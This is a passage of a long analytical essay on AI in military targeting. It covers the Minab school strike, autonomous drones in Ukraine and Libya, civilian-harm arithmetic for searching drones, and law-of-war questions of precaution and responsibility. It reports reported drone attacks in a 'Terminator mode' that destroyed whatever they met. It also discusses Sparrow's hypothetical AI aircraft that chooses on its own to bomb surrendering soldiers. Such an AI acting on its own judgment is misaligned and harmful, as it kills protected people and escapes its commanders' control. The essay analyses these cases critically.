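Former officials told ProPublica that, with its full staff, the programme would have begun mapping civilian life in Iran months before the war and checked the no-strike list. That might have saved the school in Minab, but the wrong database entry had also gone uncorrected while the programme was growing. The military's own figures don't establish the effect of the cuts either. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, not counting the strikes on boats. ProPublica attributes all 153 deaths to the air campaign in Yemen and says that two strikes caused most of them. A more aggressive campaign could have raised the toll even with more specialists, though they would have had a chance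 to object to those two strikes.

In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size and roughly what most commanders had chosen the year before. The Pentagon's inspector general has since described the department's civilian protection work as largely "inactive", according to ProPublica. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (WJCT News, 2026) reports that the department was still only exploring a partial restoration at the end of August. In September, Western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

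## Weapons that select and attack without approval of each target

The American method of estimating civilian harm starts from an aim point, such as a truck beside a bakery. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon system knows the type of target and the area the weapon will search, but not the aim point. The weapon selects a specific target later, when the commander may no longer be able to see that target or intervene.

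### From the landmine to the searching drone

A weapon that attacks without approval of each target needs a stored description of what to attack, a sensor, software or a mechanism that compares the sensor's reading with the description, and a rule for when the match is good enough to attack. Some very old weapons have all of these. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The mine's description of its target is a weight on a plate, so a farmer can set it off as well as a soldier.

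The radar of the US Navy's Phalanx, a defensive gun in service since 1980, detects fast objects heading for the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires at them without an order. Few civilian objects move like that, and the crew can switch the gun off. Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an air-defence radar, then dives on it. Radar signals are also fairly distinctive, but the Harpy cannot identify people near the antenna. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the analyst Justin Bronk describes an early version of the British Brimstone missile that can find and attack vehicles within a grid its operators assign.

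A drone with a camera can search for almost anything that its developers have pictures of. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes how such a drone attacks. The drone compares the ground below with stored images of the terrain to navigate despite jamming. When it detects a shape, a model calculates the probability that the shape is a target, such as a tank. If the probability exceeds the engagement threshold, the drone locks onto the shape and dives.

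A confidence threshold works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to Air Force Times, an American general said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting program had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. With a threshold of 85 percent, a drone using that program would have attacked the wrong thing about three times out of four. The program had learned from the wrong data, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But an enemy can still make objects look different from the training pictures. After Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them.

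### Drones that finish an attack a person began

Most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine takes over after a pilot has chosen the target. Jamming often cuts the radio link close to the target, so the pilot marks a vehicle on the video while the link still works, and software then steers the drone towards it. Ukrainian drones fly the last few hundred metres this way, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Software can recognise a target from about 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The technology is cheap, and The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian company sells its simplest module for $150.

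Such a drone resembles a guided missile more than an autonomous weapon, but an operator who chose a truck as the target may be unable to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If a bus pulls up beside the truck in that time and the drone has lost its link to the operator, nobody can stop the attack.

Ukraine's interceptors, which destroy Russian Shahed attack drones, automate more of the work. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said one system handles 95 percent of an interception, from launch to impact, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. An operator still selects the target. Mistakes are also less dangerous than in strikes on ground targets, because nobody is on board a Shahed.

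Some cases are harder to classify. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reports that Ukrainian drones chose when and how to attack. Even if a person had chosen the target, the timing matters, because a vehicle that was alone at noon may have people around it five minutes later.

Onboard target recognition does not prove that a drone chooses its own targets. The Strategist reports that, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones can recognise targets onboard, and Russia already uses them extensively. The drones also relay radio signals to one another, so an operator may still be choosing the targets.

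### Weapons that find their own targets

The best-known early case is from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-backed government routed troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote, in a passage reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with rotors. The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

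This does not show that a weapon selected and killed someone without human approval. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone. The "or" also leaves open whether piloted drones did the hunting. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously. Turkish official Demir said that Turkey's forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one, so witnesses could hardly have settled the matter.

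A later claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, whose account New Scientist published in June 2026. He said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their radio link, searched for targets and attacked in "Terminator mode", according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and that two Russian soldiers died. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the technology works.

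The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes a small drone that its operators had programmed to fly to a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said it then chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets.

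The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). That makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The evidence that this drone selected a target comes from its unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. Ukrainian officials said the code on it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, but that interpretation comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, though these showed wreckage from two other drones.

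The case is still much better documented than the one in Libya, partly because some of the Russian drones failed to explode. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. If Russia encrypts its drones' computers, investigators may be unable to read the code next time.

The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The software's choice may not have caused the deaths. The drone failed to get around a nearby building, and there is no sign that it mistook the three victims for its target. A piloted drone sent to the same petrol station might have killed them too. People chose the petrol station, and the drone apparently chose which part of it to hit. One could argue that its operators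 had therefore determined the specific target, which would put the drone outside the UN characterization of September 2026.

Russia's V2U appears to leave more of the choice to software. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes it as a drone that identifies and selects its own targets, and reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Investigators can learn from a captured drone what it was able to do, but they may not be able to tell which decisions its operators had left to the software on that flight.

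Fedorov said after leaving office that Ukrainian forces were also using Russian-annexed Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from these test attacks. The tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's official position that it does not field such weapons, unless "field" excludes testing in combat.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published a survey of both sides' AI drones in the Ukraine war, titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Fifteen months later, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating there within a few years.

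### Why Ukrainian developers keep an operator

Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed by Military Times for a March 2026 article said it left the final decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of them, Aero Center, said this was "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". He also gave the practical reason that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

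Kokhanovskyy, who made the "Terminator mode" claim, co-owns Aero Center, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. Both men may be telling the truth, since the reported attack was a single test two years earlier. If so, the operator's command reflects a decision about how to use the drones, and the company or the army could reverse it.

DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically but do not fire automatically, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may be wearing the same uniform. A company representative named Vadym told the BBC that "we can enable" automatic firing, but the company first wants more experience and feedback from ground forces on when it would be safe.

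Better software would weaken some of the reasons for keeping an operator. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could spot, but a German developer expected the next version of his model to match the best pilots. There is also strong pressure to remove the operator, because Ukraine is short of soldiers, Russia hunts drone pilots, and one person could direct several autonomous drones at once. Better recognition alone is less likely to resolve concerns about civilians, because a drone can identify a tank correctly and still attack it while a family is walking past.

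### Judging an attack before anyone knows the target

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket truck somewhere in 10 square kilometres of villages and farmland. She launches a drone that will search the area for an hour and attack the first vehicle that matches the target. Images taken ten minutes before launch show 20 civilian lorries in the area, and about 60 more drive in every hour. The drone may therefore pass over about 80 civilian lorries.

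Assume that it examines each vehicle once, in random order, recognises the rocket truck 70 percent of the time, and mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for it. If it examined all 80 lorries, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55 percent

Even if the drone's software mistakes only one civilian lorry in a hundred for a rocket truck, the drone has about a 38 percent chance of hitting a civilian lorry, compared with a 48 percent chance of hitting the rocket truck. Otherwise it attacks nothing. These figures allow for cases in which the drone finds the rocket truck before it reaches a lorry it would have misidentified.

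The commander must also estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing where the explosion will be. If 2,000 people live in the area, the average density is one person per 5,000 square metres. A charge that kills everyone within 10 metres covers about 314 square metres, so the expected number of deaths is 0.06. But at half past nine a market opens, with 300 people on one hectare. If the drone finds the rocket truck there, about nine people will be within the lethal radius.

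A pilot with working video could wait until the truck had left the market before attacking. A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to search for the truck from 9:00 to 10:00 must decide beforehand whether an attack would be acceptable everywhere the truck might be in that hour. If an attack in the market would kill nine civilians and that would be excessive, she should not authorise a search that includes the market, even if the average expected death toll across the truck's possible locations is low.

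She can make the search shorter or smaller. The table assumes that civilian traffic is spread evenly over the area.

| Area searched | Duration | Civilian lorries examined | Chance of at least one false match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 square kilometres | 1 hour | 80 | 55 percent |
| 10 square kilometres | 15 minutes | 35 | 30 percent |
| 2 square kilometres | 1 hour | 16 | 15 percent |
| 2 square kilometres | 15 minutes | 7 | 7 percent |

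A 15-minute search would also end before the market opens. But a drone confined to 2 square kilometres will find the rocket truck only if the truck is there, so the commander needs to know roughly where it is. A wider search is more useful when she knows less, but she is then less able to judge what the drone might hit.

Limiting the type of target may help more than either. If the drone may attack only tanks, far fewer civilian vehicles will resemble its targets, but it can't be used against rocket trucks. Limiting the number of attacks reduces the damage from a bad target description. Errors by drones with the same software are not independent, so ten drones could all mistake the same model of farm lorry for a rocket truck.

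Recall is the limit that conflicts most with the reason for using these weapons. Calling a drone back requires a radio link, and armed forces want autonomous drones largely because links fail. Beyond radio contact, only limits stored on board still work, such as a timer, an instruction to land without exploding when the time is up, and a geographic boundary, which requires that the drone can determine its position.

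### Surrender, wounds and mistaken identity

Drones sometimes find soldiers they must not attack. The law of war protects a soldier who clearly shows that he is surrendering, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does not keep fighting or try to escape. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC that a human should make the final decision in such cases, although AI would make it "easier to decide".

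A drone may not be able to see the gesture. Suppose its camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance of 1 kilometre, a standing man is about three pixels tall, and his raised arms are invisible. At 100 metres he is about 30 pixels tall and an arm is less than two pixels thick, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour will reach him in under four seconds. A zoom lens would help but would narrow the drone's view, and a slower approach would help but would make the drone easier to hit.

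A model trained to recognise soldiers will still classify a man with his hands up as a soldier, unless its developers have also trained it to recognise surrender. A surrendering soldier might instead drop his rifle, wave a cloth, kneel, or walk towards the enemy as an attacker would. If raised hands always stopped the drone, some soldiers would fake surrender and resume fighting once it had gone. Pilots face the same problem, but they can keep watching, ask a colleague, or guide the soldier to captivity.

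Wounds may be even harder to recognise. A heat camera may show nearly the same shape for a man too badly wounded to fight, a sleeping soldier and a sniper lying in wait, but the law protects only the wounded man. A bandage or a comrade dragging him would be a clue only if the camera can detect it and the developers included such scenes in the training data.

Civilians can also resemble fighters. A farmer might wear an old army jacket and carry a long tool over his shoulder. An army could give its own soldiers transmitters that signal its drones not to attack, which would ease DevDroid's concern about uniforms. But if it also gave them to every farmer in the search area, enemy soldiers could get them and use them for protection.

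The proposed bans on autonomous weapons that target people would prevent many of these cases, but a drone restricted to vehicles could still attack a rocket truck as its crew climbed out with their hands up.

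## What the law of war requires, and who answers for a wrongful strike

The law of war binds people and states, not machines. If a drone kills a truck crew with their hands up, lawyers ask what the people behind the drone knew, what they could have checked, and whether they should have launched it at all. They ask much the same about an officer who approved a strike on a person named on a list or a building in a database.

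### How much certainty an attacker needs

Nobody can be certain of every target in a war, and no treaty sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I says only that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 has a similar rule for homes and schools. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty says that people of doubtful status should count as civilians until further information is available. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said nearly the same in the *Galić* case, as van Coller notes in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. An attacker who is in doubt therefore has reason to find out more before attacking.

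Armed forces disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. In another post in that series, Nasu and Watts (2023), law professors at West Point, write that Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", while Norway, in its manual, weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Under the Red Cross guidance on direct participation, which Leins and Durham quote in Articles of War, the standard also varies with the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

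Under the Red Cross standard, a soldier needs less evidence to fire at a man who seems to be aiming a rifle at her than an air force needs to bomb a junior suspect asleep at home. The air force can watch the suspect for another week, and a mistake would kill his family too.

The United States long rejected any presumption of civilian status. Since 2023, its manual has said that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts think this goes further than the Protocol because it applies even when there is no doubt. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objects in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that he could not have told a commander what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt welcomes the change.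 In his view, commanders must conclude that the target is military, but some remaining uncertainty does not rule out an attack.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people with suspect scores between 70 and 80 are fighters. The taxi driver, whose score is 74, then has a 40 percent chance of being a civilian, which is surely doubt by any of these standards. If 90 percent were fighters, an officer could argue that soldiers often act on less certainty. But he could reduce the remaining doubt by listening to the driver's calls, and under the *Galić* wording he should do so before anyone attacks.

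The American wording is riskier here. If a high score alone counts as information indicating that a man is a fighter, any score above the threshold automatically overcomes the presumption, and whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt the law allows.

The Protocol's rule protects nobody if the attacker has no doubt, and the attacker may have had no doubt about the school in Minab because its entry was outdated.

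### Whether speed excuses a skipped check

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and equipment available. A patrol under fire, for example, may have only seconds to verify a target. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, presented the revised manual in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

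Who created the time pressure matters a great deal. If a truck is about to fire rockets at a town, people may die while the attacker waits for a fresh image. But planners who choose to strike 1,000 fixed sites on the first day of a war could usually strike fewer or start checking earlier. Bill Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that the long military build-up gave American planners "every incentive and opportunity" to examine their first targets with great care.

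A reviewer who gets 14 minutes for a file may have done everything he could in that time, but his commander could have given him an hour. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can therefore extend up the chain of command to the highest levels. Völkerrechtsblog similarly cites an expert report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. On this view, a force that leaves no time for a check cannot claim that the check was infeasible.

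Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, fear that if thousands of strikes in a few days become normal, lawyers may start to judge what is "feasible" and "reasonable" by that pace. More civilian deaths would then count as unavoidable accidents.

Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, that only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran had ever been fully developed, and that the agency's leaders accepted the backlog. If he is right, the checks that might have saved the school were overdue years before there was any time pressure.

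Using software may also add to what a commander must check. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify covers the reliability of the system as well as the target. Marta Bo, in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), notes that targeting platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag old data. She argues that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Four months later, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed such warnings about targets in Iran. If that is correct, the software had already done the first part of the check, and people only had to act on its warnings.

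### The legality of the Minab strike

Most published analyses conclude that the United States failed to take feasible precautions in Minab. They disagree more about distinction, because lawyers differ on whether an honest mistake can breach it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) treats the duty as objective, so that an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attacker believed. It adds that the United States considers the duty met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. In *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), Rona doubts that the strike breached the duty if the planners sincerely believed the building was part of the naval base.

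| Analysis | Distinction | Precautions | War crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rona | Doubtful, if the mistake was in good faith | Almost certainly breached | Yes under US law, unclear under international law |
| Boothby | Apparently breached | For the inquiry to establish | Only if intentional |
| Just Security | Breached on its face | Breached | Unlikely without evidence of intent |
| Asser Institute | The school was the direct object of the attack | Seriously breached | Hard to deny intent or conscious risk-taking |
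| Kumar | The attack may have been indiscriminate | Probably breached | Possible, if those responsible were reckless |

All five appeared in March or April 2026, before the report of the bypassed warnings and before the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The case on precautions is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anybody's state of mind. The target was a fixed building, recent pictures showed a school, and the planners had weeks to prepare.

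The United States has a possible defence. Kumar notes that under the US manual, mistakes and poor military judgement do not by themselves breach the duty to take precautions. That would help if someone had looked at a recent picture and misread it, but no public evidence shows that anyone did.

Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and those that followed. If the teacher who put the gap at less than a minute is right, nobody could have reassessed it in time. The relevant decision would then be the earlier one, to assign several missiles to the building.

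Iran also had duties under Article 58, which requires a government to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Boothby considers the school's location beside a military compound a clear breach. But the Protocol expressly provides that one side's breach does not release the other from its own duties.

### Weighing civilian lives against military advantage

Proportionality hardly arises if the attacker thinks the target has no civilians in it, so Rona sets it aside for Minab. In most other attacks, somebody has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. For example, destroying a rocket truck beside a bakery might kill ten people in the queue and would remove a few rockets from the war.

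An analyst could try to express the threat from the rockets in lives by estimating that they would have killed three people. That estimate depends on whether the crew would have fired, whether the rockets would have hit anything, and whether another truck would have replaced this one. It also leaves out whether a soldier's life counts as much as a bystander's. The experts who reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values.

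Courts deal with this by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In *Galić*, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A sincere belief is therefore not enough, but a court also cannot convict a commander just because the strike turned out worse than anyone could have expected. Within those limits, two commanders may reach different decisions and both act lawfully.

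Commanders already rely on figures they couldn't calculate themselves, such as the blast radius of a bomb. A reasonable commander doesn't need to understand every line of the software, but she must know what a forecast counts, how old the data are, and how often similar forecasts have been wrong. If she knows that a forecast of six deaths is based on phone traffic across a whole neighbourhood, she can't treat it as a count of the people in one building. If nobody will tell her what a forecast is based on, relying on it seems unreasonable unless independent tests have shown that the system works. Leins and Durham ask how far commanders can be expected to question data from commercial suppliers, and the law has no clear answer yet.

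A program that also recommends whether to proceed is more troubling, because it must already contain a rule for how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a given number of rockets. Somebody chose that rule, perhaps a programmer years earlier, and a commander who follows the recommendation adopts it without seeing it.

People disagree about whether a person should make this judgement for each attack or whether a commander can make it in advance. The Red Cross has long argued that legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot hand these duties to a machine. Those who want a separate human judgement for every strike add that attackers can meet their duty to call off a mistaken attack only if somebody is watching.

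The US manual also says that the rules bind people and not weapons, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that a weapon need not make legal judgements. A commander who fires a cruise missile has to judge the attack before launch, perhaps an hour before impact. Supporters of autonomous weapons say she can do the same for a drone that operates within set limits, and that the drone's software could improve on the missile by aborting the attack when people appear near the target.

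The comparison with a cruise missile is weaker for drones that search for their targets. An officer who fires a cruise missile knows which building it will hit, but one who launches a searching drone has to judge every place it might strike. That may be possible over empty sea, but probably not over a market town.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. If an hour of searching and five strikes are a single attack, one judgement beforehand may cover them all. If each strike is a separate attack, it is much harder to argue that the commander has judged each one. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle the question.

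### Weapons reviews and targeting software

Article 36 requires reviews of new weapons. Officials check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A rifle will behave in the field much as it did in the test, but a drone that learned to recognise trucks from pictures of summer farmland may do much worse in snow. Its reviewers can reasonably approve it only for conditions like those in the test. They would need to review it again after the developers retrain it or the army sends it somewhere new.

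It is less clear whether states must review decision-support systems. A program such as Lavender injures nobody by itself, and armies don't conduct weapons reviews of maps or files. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and using a system to select thousands of targets looks very much like a method of warfare. Völkerrechtsblog notes the dispute and suggests it may matter less than it seems, because Article 57 separately requires care in choosing the means and methods of each attack.

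The article's purpose supports a review, since changing a threshold can endanger more civilians than changing a bomb. But a pass-or-fail review would be of little use, because almost any database *could* support a lawful attack. Reviewers would have to set conditions, such as a minimum threshold, a maximum age for the data, and a second source for every target, and later check whether officers had followed them.

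### Why war crimes law fits machine error badly

A state can breach the law of war without anyone committing a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. If an officer orders a strike that kills children because a database wrongly lists a civilian site as a naval facility, his belief that he was attacking a naval facility helps to defend him.

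Failing to take precautions is the easiest breach to establish in Minab, but the hardest to prosecute internationally because it is not a separate crime under the Statute. Rona, who worked on the Statute's Elements of Crimes for the Red Cross, says the drafters deliberately left it out because they thought the standards too vague for criminal punishment.

Recklessness could fill part of this gap. A reckless person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The judges in *Galić* held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a court could convict someone who shelled a town at an unjustifiably high risk to civilians, even if that person didn't want any of them to die. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based international law experts said that the Minab strike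 could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

Other lawyers read the law more narrowly. According to Just Security, neither negligence nor gross negligence would satisfy the Rome Statute, and the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Bo suggests addressing this by treating a gross failure to verify as evidence that the attackers accepted the risk. The bypassed warnings would be useful evidence of this. They reportedly flagged that targets needed new checks but did not identify one as a school, so they support a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge.

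An officer who approves strikes from a suspect list can be almost certain that he is approving the death of at least one civilian, even though each target is probably a fighter. Older cases did not raise this problem. If he approves 50 names from a list that he knows to be 90 percent correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are fighters is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Whether his near-certainty amounts to knowledge depends on whether a court looks at each strike or at the whole batch. No court appears to have decided this.

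### Operators, commanders and developers

The person who launches the weapon usually bears the least responsibility. Rona says a subordinate would be criminally liable only if he knew his orders were unlawful, or if they were manifestly unlawful, like an order to kill prisoners. An officer who fires at coordinates that look valid meets neither condition.

Just Security considers *dereliction of duty* under US military law the more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, at least through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to service members, and it would treat a strike that killed more than 150 people as a failure to do one's job.

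Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or *should have known* that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps against them. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but that is the statute's test for civilian superiors. There must also be a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. If the analyst, the reviewer and the pilot all made honest mistakes, a general who ignored a faulty system is not liable under this rule.

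Prosecutors may therefore do better to examine a commander's own decisions. Rona thinks those who set the policies face more legal risk than those who carried out the strike, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's praise of "maximum lethality" could count against him if it led to looser rules. Rona also argues that the US War Crimes Act already covers the Minab strike, because it incorporates a 1907 rule on sparing buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. This argument works only if a court treats a school as such a building. Just Security reads the Act more narrowly, emphasising its exceptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks.

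No prosecution seems likely soon. The International Criminal Court lacks jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, and Rona sees no prospect of a case under the current administration. But he believes no time limit applies to the American offence, so a later government could bring charges. Some other countries could also prosecute suspects who travel there.

A developer does not commit a war crime by writing software that later misidentifies a target, but one who knowingly helped an army attack civilians could be an accomplice. Civil claims are also difficult, because American courts often protect a military contractor that built what the government specified and disclosed the dangers it knew of. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data in Maven, which is consistent with how such work is usually divided, since customers usually supply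 the data. That argument would be weaker for a company that had hidden a high error rate or advertised a check that its software didn't perform.

### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A victim's government has to show a breach of international law that is attributable to that state, but it need not prove that any individual soldier intended the harm. This makes state responsibility the best fit for machine error, since a government cannot defend itself by blaming the software it used.

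The responsible state must investigate and make full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation. In practice, the United States usually makes voluntary payments without admitting wrongdoing, and Kumar says these are not intended to meet the international standard. States can also be hard to sue because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. In the UN Security Council, the United States can veto binding measures.

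Past American inquiries have rarely led to prosecutions. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It denied that this was a war crime because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts, and it imposed only minor discipline. Kumar cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who argue that such "mistakes" often result from predictable failures in the system. If so, treating each one as a separate accident makes the next more likely.

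### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility.

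The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could do such things, and a machine that learns will act in ways they can't predict. Sparrow compared them to parents, whom we stop blaming for what their children do as adults. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose to kill these soldiers, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her. The machine did choose, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

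The usual reply is that whoever deploys an unreliable system is responsible for taking that risk. A commander who releases a drone knowing it has about a 38 percent chance of hitting a civilian lorry cannot claim to be surprised when it does. She could not predict which lorry it would hit, but she knew what kind of harm to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument from civil law for AI agents generally, which it defines to include autonomous weapons. It argues that a deployer need only foresee the kind of harm, so a system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and not an excuse.

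This is a good answer for the weapons that exist now. The drones in Ukraine look for shapes that people have trained them to find, and none of them calculates the burden of keeping prisoners. But it holds the deployer responsible only for taking a risk, which is a lesser charge than deliberate killing, and only if the deployer knew or should have known of the risk. If the tests were honest, the limits were strict and the drone still made a one-in-a-million mistake, there may be nobody to blame. The same is true when a well-maintained missile fails in flight, and few people think that makes all missiles immoral.

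Minab points to a different gap. Analysts, targeting staff and commanders all reportedly made mistakes, but perhaps none serious enough for a conviction. Rona considers it dangerous in itself for responsibility to be spread this widely, because people who don't expect to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent one.

Woodcock and Dorsey add that complex systems make it harder to trace who had which information and who ignored it. Bo recommends tamper-resistant logs of decisions. For a strike like the one in Minab, a useful log would record what the software displayed, how old the data were, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them. Such a log might also have shown whether AI played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in 2024.

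## The arguments for and against AI in targeting

Defenders of AI in targeting point out that people have long attacked the wrong targets without it, and argue that machines could make fewer mistakes. Some critics doubt this, and others would object even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Machines without fear or anger

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz, who oppose autonomous weapons, quote an early defence of them by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote that designers can build unmanned systems "without emotions that cloud their judgment". A soldier who has just lost a friend may want revenge, and a frightened one may shoot at anything that moves. A machine feels neither anger nor fear, and because it has no life to lose, an army could program it to hold fire when a soldier would be too afraid to wait.

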